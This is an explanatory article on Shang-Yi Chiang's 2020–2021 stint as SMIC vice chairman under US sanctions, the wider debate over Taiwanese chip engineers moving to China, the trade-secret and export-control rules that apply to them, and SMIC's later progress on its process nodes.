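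A Commerce official called the rule a "forward-looking technology redline" on a press call, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). The official said SMIC was still producing mostly at older nodes and would need American tools to reach volume production at 10 nanometres. Another official claimed "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military. SMIC has denied having military ties. Yicai Global's *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses* reports a statement in which the company conceded that the listing would hurt its work at 10 nanometres and below.

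The decision strengthened Chiang's technical argument, because SMIC had more reason to improve what it could do with older nodes if it could not get the machines for newer ones. By the end of the month, analysts in Caixin Global's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) thought a future built on older technology was "all but certain". But SMIC could not fully avoid the sanctions by turning to packaging. On the day of the decision, the department also listed SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that SMIC had helped to found.

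The museum's interviewer asked Chiang whether he had understood these limits when he joined. He answered that the sanctions came three days later. His dates are right, but SMIC had already been in trouble with the US government for months.

| Date in 2020 | American action |
|---|---|
| September | The Commerce Department requires American suppliers to obtain licences before providing certain technology to SMIC |
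| September | News reports that the department is considering the Entity List for SMIC |
| 12 November | President Trump bans American investment in companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military |
| Early December | The Pentagon puts SMIC on its list of such companies |
| 15 December | SMIC appoints Chiang |
| 18 December | The Commerce Department adds SMIC to the Entity List |

*China's biggest chipmaker added to Entity List*, a trade article, includes the September reports and describes the punishment as "a long time coming". Before the listing, Nikkei Asia had reported that American pressure was forcing SMIC to delay expansion and cut spending, and it described Chiang's appointment as part of the response to that pressure. Liang also wrote in his letter that American pressure was seriously threatening SMIC's advanced technology.

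Chiang almost certainly knew about all this. He may not have expected the Entity List so soon, or known exactly what the department would restrict, and the 10-nanometre rule was new. But he joined a company that was clearly a target, and he didn't mention that in his answer to the interviewer.

### An American at SMIC

Chiang was born in Chongqing, grew up in Taiwan and became an American citizen. He said the listing "did bother me a lot" because of his citizenship and got him "into some problems", which he did not describe. The listing did not forbid Americans to work for SMIC, and Washington's rule on American personnel came in October 2022, after he had left. But export controls cover technical knowledge as well as machines, so an American executive had reason to be careful about what he told SMIC's engineers.

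He also felt that the Chinese government, which had a lot of influence over SMIC, did not trust him. In the interview he imagined its view of him: "this guy's not only Taiwanese, he's also U.S. citizen." He said only "that government", but the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip veteran calls working for China's top foundry SMIC a 'foolish'* takes this to mean the mainland government, the only reading that makes much sense in context.

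Chiang gave no example of a decision from which officials excluded him, so this is only his impression. It is believable because SMIC was trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, and its new vice chairman was subject to American law. People in Taiwan were also calling him a traitor. He complained about this to DeepTech and said he had promised, when he left TSMC, not to poach its staff or leak its secrets.

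### The resignations of November 2021

Zhou Zixue, the chairman who had recruited Chiang, stepped down in September 2021 for health reasons. During Chiang's first spell at SMIC, the friend who had invited him had also left before he did.

On 11 November SMIC (2021) announced that Chiang had resigned from all three positions "in order to spend more time with his family". He confirmed that he had no disagreement with the board. The family reason was at least partly true, though companies use such phrases for many kinds of departure. Chiang was in his mid-70s, his family was in America, and he went home to the San Francisco Bay Area.

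Liang left the board on the same day but remained co-chief executive. Two non-executive directors also resigned, Goh reported for Reuters. Orme concluded that the faction in favour of newer nodes had won, "quite probably with Beijing approval". Chiang's exit fits that theory, while the loss of Liang's board seat fits it less well. Liang's loss of the seat was probably not a demotion, because Zhao, the other co-chief executive, gave up his own seat in August 2022, according to SMIC's *Resignation of Directors, Appointment of Director and Change of Board Committee Chairman*.

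Chiang's plans for packaging had produced few results by the time he left, when Orme was still describing it as something one faction wanted SMIC to develop. He had only eleven months to build a packaging business, about as long as TSMC had needed just to get CoWoS working. SMIC's main investments that year were ordinary chip plants, including an $8.87 billion plant in Shanghai and a $2.35 billion plant in Shenzhen. A worldwide chip shortage had made its existing processes very profitable. Third-quarter revenue was $1.42 billion, 31 percent higher than a year earlier, and chips at 28 and 14 nanometres brought in 18.2 percent of it, up from 14.6 percent.

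### Regret and later work

In March 2022 Chiang told the Computer History Museum that joining SMIC as an executive was "one of the foolish things I've done". At the end of the interview he said more broadly, "I made the wrong decision to go to China." That could include HSMC, although he skips it in his account, going straight from his seat on SMIC's board to the vice chairmanship.

The reasons he gave were the sanctions, his discomfort as an American citizen, the government's distrust and the earlier damage to his reputation, so he was not necessarily admitting that he had wronged Taiwan or TSMC. He also said in the interview that he judges decisions by their results. By that test, joining SMIC was clearly a mistake, but the test doesn't show whether he should have known better in December 2020.

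Chiang said in the interview that he had retired for the third time and had no plan to go back to work. Later that year Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer best known for assembling iPhones, reportedly hired him to advise on its semiconductor strategy. By June 2026, at about 80, he was chairman of ShunSin, a packaging company in the Foxconn group. DIGITIMES's *蔣尚義看好訊芯CPO封裝潛力 延攬台積老友左大川、張美玲任獨董* (2026) reports that he had recruited two former TSMC colleagues, 左大川 (Steve Tso) and 張美玲, as independent directors.

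Chiang still focuses on packaging. At ShunSin's annual meeting, he promoted the company's ability to mass-produce co-packaged optics, which put optical connections in the same package as a chip so that data can travel as light. He also pointed to Foxconn's experience of packaging chips on large panels instead of round wafers, according to 中央社's *蔣尚義：訊芯具CPO量產能力 掌握面板級封裝商機* (2026). Liang is still co-chief executive of SMIC. He rarely appears in public, but SMIC granted him more than 80,000 restricted share units in April 2026, and TIME magazine named him on its 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence, according to 三立新聞網's *梁孟松低調神隱4年* (2026).

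## The debate over Taiwanese chip engineers working in China

The debate over engineers leaving for China predates Chiang's case. When Richard Chang founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000, he took several hundred employees with him, according to Nikkei's *Taiwan loses 3,000 chip engineers to 'Made in China 2025'*. TSMC later sued SMIC successfully over patents and trade secrets.

### What people argue

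Meng Chih-cheng, an associate professor at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University, told Nikkei that Beijing wanted "to bring Taiwanese talent to the mainland and hollow out Taiwan." China claims Taiwan as its territory and offers Taiwanese workers and companies special benefits, so Meng sees generous job offers as partly political. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Behind the Headlines* adds that Taiwan has invested heavily in universities and technical training, and risks becoming a "talent factory" for other countries.

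Brazil and Brazil (2025) also make a military version of this argument in *Star Hostage*. They discuss the "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips. They fear that the shield will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make the same chips, and want to reduce the flow of engineers from TSMC to its Chinese competitors.

Hui He, who leads chip research in China for the analysis firm Omdia, rejected this view. She said Chinese companies hired in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States because they needed products and markets, and were "all abiding by market principles." She pointed out that Western and Taiwanese chip companies also hire local people in China. TSMC has plants in Shanghai and Nanjing.

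The engineers tend to talk about their careers. One man in his 50s told Nikkei it was "only natural to want to launch a big project." His salary had more than doubled, and his new employer paid for his child's private school. Dan Wang, then an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, said that Chinese companies also gave engineers chances to advance that they would not have had at home.

Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research company Gartner, doubted that hiring famous people achieved much. He said it was "not that easy just to hire some leaders" and then suddenly run an advanced plant. China was building so many plants at once that they competed for staff, and new engineers took years to train. Chiang's views on the scale and money a chip plant needs also suggest that hiring leaders is not enough.

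Sheng's comments appeared in Nikkei Asia's August 2020 article *China hires over 100 TSMC engineers in push for chip leadership*, in which an unnamed industry executive also said that losing 100 employees might hardly affect TSMC, while losing several dozen could cause a small chip developer to collapse. So some Taiwanese companies have good reason to worry, even if Sheng is right about what China gains.

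### Chiang's promise and HSMC's hiring

On 14 December 2020, Chiang responded to the people who called him a traitor in an interview with 問芯Voice, a channel run by DeepTech. According to a summary AAStocks published the next day, he repeated his promise to TSMC not to recruit its staff or reveal its secrets, said that nothing HSMC did could have hurt TSMC, and asked why people made him out to be a traitor.

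Chiang was right that HSMC did TSMC little harm, but that was because HSMC failed. If its plan had worked, it would have competed with TSMC for orders. His defence is stronger on secrets, because there seems to be no public evidence that he revealed any.

The promise about staff is harder to defend, because Nikkei Asia reported that HSMC and another new company, QXIC in Jinan, had together hired more than 100 veteran engineers and managers from TSMC since 2019. Former TSMC executives led both companies, and each employed more than 50 of the recruits. Chiang declined to comment for the article.

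None of the reports describes Chiang approaching anyone at TSMC. HSMC's founders had paid an equipment dealer to find engineers, and some of those hired may already have left TSMC by then. But Chiang was chief executive and general manager while HSMC was hiring, and two of its engineers said that he was the main reason they had joined. He may have kept the exact terms of his promise, but his reputation still attracted engineers to HSMC.

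According to Nikkei Asia's sources, the hiring made TSMC worry about its trade secrets, and it asked equipment makers to renew a pledge not to sell the Chinese projects any tools customised for TSMC. The projects hired only a small share of TSMC's roughly 50,000 employees. TSMC put its annual staff turnover at less than 5 percent, which could mean more than 2,000 departures a year, though most of those leaving would not have been veterans joining a would-be competitor.

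Some of Chiang's Taiwanese critics talked about treason, but Colley Hwang, the president of DIGITIMES Asia, wondered how he could have "made the same mistake twice" by returning to SMIC. In *The lesson from Shang-Yi Chiang (2)*, Hwang also wondered whether other Taiwanese in China met the distrust Chiang described or only he did. He advised people who make a choice to face it.

### Trade secrets and know-how

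Chiang's promise covered TSMC's secrets, but engineers cannot forget what they learned at a former employer. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact temperatures, gas flows and timings of a production step would normally qualify. Engineers can usually take their know-how, the broader skill they gain by doing the work, to their next job.

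Chiang's move to TSMC in 1997 shows how valuable know-how can be. He brought experience from Hewlett-Packard but, by his account, no documents. He told the Computer History Museum about a TSMC engineer who designed transistors by picking any combination of settings that met the requirements, without checking nearby settings. No factory can hit a setting exactly every time, so a design that fails at nearby settings will produce faulty chips. An experienced engineer knows to look for a wide range of settings that work, and can teach this to others without stealing files.

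Having taken no documents is not a complete defence, because an engineer who memorises a secret recipe and writes it down for a new employer has still revealed a trade secret.

Knowledge of what fails is harder to classify. At 0.18 micron, TSMC chose a liquid insulator that proved unreliable, and Chiang later learned that Texas Instruments had made the same mistake. A former TSMC engineer could have saved a new employer a great deal of time by warning it against the material. Whether that warning would share general experience or disclose a trade secret depends on how widely the industry knew of the problem, and a court might struggle to decide.

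Taiwanese courts were strict with Liang Mong-song after he went to Samsung. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from revealing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, even though his non-compete period had already ended. The ruling in effect restricted where he could use his knowledge, but only temporarily, and he joined SMIC in 2017.

The case of UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory-chip maker, was more like ordinary theft. In 2018, American prosecutors accused the two companies of illegally obtaining technology from the American company Micron while UMC developed a memory process for Jinhua (Kawakami 2019). UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

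Chiang's own move from Hewlett-Packard is a good argument against treating every departing engineer as a thief. About 80 percent of his university class left Taiwan for American graduate schools in the summer of 1969, and Taiwan later benefited greatly from people who returned with experience of American industry. But Hewlett-Packard had little to lose, because it was winding down its chip business and was a potential TSMC customer. SMIC competed directly with TSMC, and the American government did not regard Taiwan as a military threat. The parallel helps Chiang against the charge of stealing but doesn't answer Meng, whose objection would apply even if no engineer stole anything.

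### How many engineers went

The usual estimate is that 3,000 Taiwanese chip engineers have gone to China. Nikkei reported this figure in December 2019, as did TechNode's *Upwards of 3000 Taiwanese chip engineers have moved to China* (2019), and both cited the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly. MrOrz, a contributor to the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts, traced the figure to a Business Weekly cover story published more than a year earlier, in July 2018, about "3,000 Taiwanese mercenaries in China".

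It is unclear how the magazine arrived at the figure of 3,000. Analysts at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Nikkei that it appeared to be accurate, which gives it some support but is not a separate count. Nikkei described the figure as nearly a tenth of Taiwan's roughly 40,000 engineers in chip research and development, but 3,000 is 7.5 percent of 40,000. Even that share may be too high, because the 3,000 may include production engineers, who are not counted in the 40,000.

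*Taiwanese engineers lured to mainland China as chip makers go into overdrive*, published in the South China Morning Post in 2018, gave a lower count. It reported that more than 300 senior engineers had moved to mainland chipmakers so far that year, after nearly 1,000 since Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the lower one covers senior people who moved over about four years, while Business Weekly's seems to include anyone from Taiwan's chip industry then working in China, some of whom could have been there since SMIC's founding.

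No newer count of chip engineers seems to exist. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that the number of Taiwanese working in China in any job fell from more than 400,000 before the pandemic to 231,000 in 2024. Hui He thinks recruitment of chip engineers has also slowed in the last three to five years, partly because of tighter rules and partly because China now trains more of its own.

Brazil and Brazil searched profiles on MaiMai, a Chinese site similar to LinkedIn, and found dozens of former TSMC specialists in technical jobs at Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. However, their search focused on movement from TSMC's plants in China, where many of the workers are presumably mainland Chinese. Such moves can take know-how out of TSMC, but the search doesn't measure emigration from Taiwan.

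Taiwan's chip industry was short of 34,000 workers in May 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's semiconductor talent shortage reaches 34,000 in May* (2025). Three thousand people would fill less than a tenth of those vacancies. Their loss matters more if they were the most experienced people, and headhunters were being paid to find experienced engineers.

### Taiwan's rules

In 2013 Taiwan made it a crime to leak trade secrets abroad, with prison terms of up to ten years. At the end of April 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment companies to take down advertisements for jobs in mainland China, and threatened heavier penalties if the jobs were in chipmaking. The order applied to job sites and headhunters, so engineers could still take jobs in China that they found without their help.

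In 2022 Taiwan's legislature added a crime of economic espionage to the National Security Act, covering the theft of trade secrets in "national core critical technologies" for the benefit of China or another outside power. According to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) in *Investing In... 2026*, the maximum sentence is 12 years in prison, with a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (about $3.1 million). The government published its first list of these technologies in December 2023. Its 22 entries include chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below and some kinds of advanced packaging, both fields Chiang worked in.

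The legislature also restricted travel. People who work on government-funded research into these technologies, or did so in the previous three years, may need approval before they enter mainland China.

Most prosecutions have been for operating in Taiwan without the government's permission, which Chinese companies need. Many chip companies have set up offices there without it. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which opens with a chip designer in Hsinchu. In 2020, without moving to China, he joined what he thought was an American company, at about double the industry's average salary. The colleagues who received his designs at weekly meetings were all in Nanjing.

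Taiwan's Investigation Bureau told Rest of World that it had investigated 166 technology cases involving hidden Chinese ties over six years. Rest of World found court records for 36, all of which ended in convictions for operating without approval. There may be more, because cases become public only after a judgment. The bureau also closed 67 investigations into trade secrets. A Hsinchu prosecutor said that a missing permit is much easier to prove than a stolen secret. His office prosecutes about 70 percent of its illegal-operation cases and about 20 percent of its trade-secret cases.

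The bureau has raided companies regularly. Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022) describes ten raids in the last week of May 2022, just after the legislature changed the law. Edwards writes that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the Taipei Times (2022), which reported in April 2022 that about 100 companies were under investigation and that the bureau had raided 27 others or questioned their owners.

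In March 2025, the bureau said that SMIC had posed as a Samoan company to set up a subsidiary near Hsinchu and hire engineers, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. That August, the bureau announced searches of 70 places in a case involving 16 companies, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In March 2026, it announced an investigation of 11 more companies, and Lee reported for Reuters that agents had questioned 90 people. It announced an investigation of another 17 companies that August. These cases are the weak point in Hui He's argument about market principles, since a company that only wants to compete for staff has no need to disguise where it is from.

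None of these Taiwanese rules would clearly have stopped Chiang. A friend invited him onto SMIC's board, its chairman later brought him back, and a dealer in Shanghai found him for HSMC, so the order on advertising would have made little difference. He probably would not have needed approval to travel, because he had left full-time work at TSMC three years before the first of these posts and TSMC's research was not a government project. The espionage law would have applied only if he had handed over secrets.

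### The American rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. For processors, the rule covered plants that worked at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or used FinFETs or other non-flat transistors. "Support" included shipping or servicing equipment and arranging for others to do so, even if the equipment was not American.

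Chiang was an American citizen, and SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips with FinFETs when he was vice chairman, so he would have needed a licence or had to stay away from the company's most important work. The department's guidance left out packaging at separate plants, so he might have been able to pursue his favourite project, but a vice chairman probably could not have avoided SMIC's other work.

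His earlier seat on SMIC's board would probably have fallen outside the rule, because SMIC did not produce 14-nanometre chips in volume until after he left in 2019 and he had no part in daily operations. Whether the rule would have covered his work at HSMC is less certain because the company never made a chip. Still, an American who used his contacts to bring a lithography machine to a plant designed for 7-nanometre chips would have needed legal advice.

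Chiang was in Taiwan that October for a Foxconn event. He told Chen and Ke that the new restrictions were political and perhaps an American bargaining chip, and that he couldn't see how they would affect Taiwan's chip industry (*Shang-Yi Chiang says he will never return to work in China*).

### SMIC without Chiang

One of Chiang's stories about TSMC complicates the claim that individuals matter little. In 1999 WaferTech, its American factory, was performing far worse than TSMC's plants in Taiwan. A vice president met with 20 people for ten minutes each and told them to be ready to move in three weeks. They included a factory manager and people from every area of engineering and production. They stayed for two years and, by Chiang's account, fixed the factory. But this small group was a complete team that had worked in one system, and it had a working plant and TSMC's support.

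Liang had something similar on a larger scale at SMIC, with more than 2,000 engineers and a company that could pay for equipment. In his letter of December 2020 he wrote that SMIC had finished developing its 7-nanometre process. Later evidence supported this claim. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In 2023 it found a more capable one in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

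SMIC did this without an EUV lithography machine, by making repeated exposures with older deep ultraviolet machines. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so the method is expensive and tends to produce more faulty chips. Making it work takes great skill, so the case for Liang's importance is strong here. But SMIC also needed very good foreign machines, and it could still buy many of them. The Dutch government did not restrict ASML's best deep ultraviolet models until 2023.

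Progress after that was slower. In December 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max was made with a newer SMIC process, N+3. It was denser than the 7-nanometre process but much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. This fits Liang's warning in 2020 that full development of 5 nanometres would have to wait for EUV. TSMC was by then starting volume production at 2 nanometres. It had been about three generations ahead of SMIC when Chiang joined SMIC's board in 2016, and it was still two or three ahead nine years later. Liang and his engineers had kept SMIC advancing under sanctions, which few people expected, but they had not caught up with TSMC. In September 2026 Edwards reported expert estimates that China was three to ten years behind TSMC in the most advanced chips.

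Equipment limits how many chips SMIC can make as well as how advanced they are. SMIC manufactures processors for Huawei's Ascend series, China's main alternative to Nvidia's artificial intelligence chips. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 such chips that year. Huawei had also obtained some of the silicon from TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an Ascend 910B, and TSMC stopped supplying a customer whose order matched it. These finished chips immediately made up for production capacity that Huawei could not have gained by recruiting engineers.

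Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, joins two large processor chips in one package. Chiang had argued for years that Chinese companies should use this method to get more performance from older nodes.
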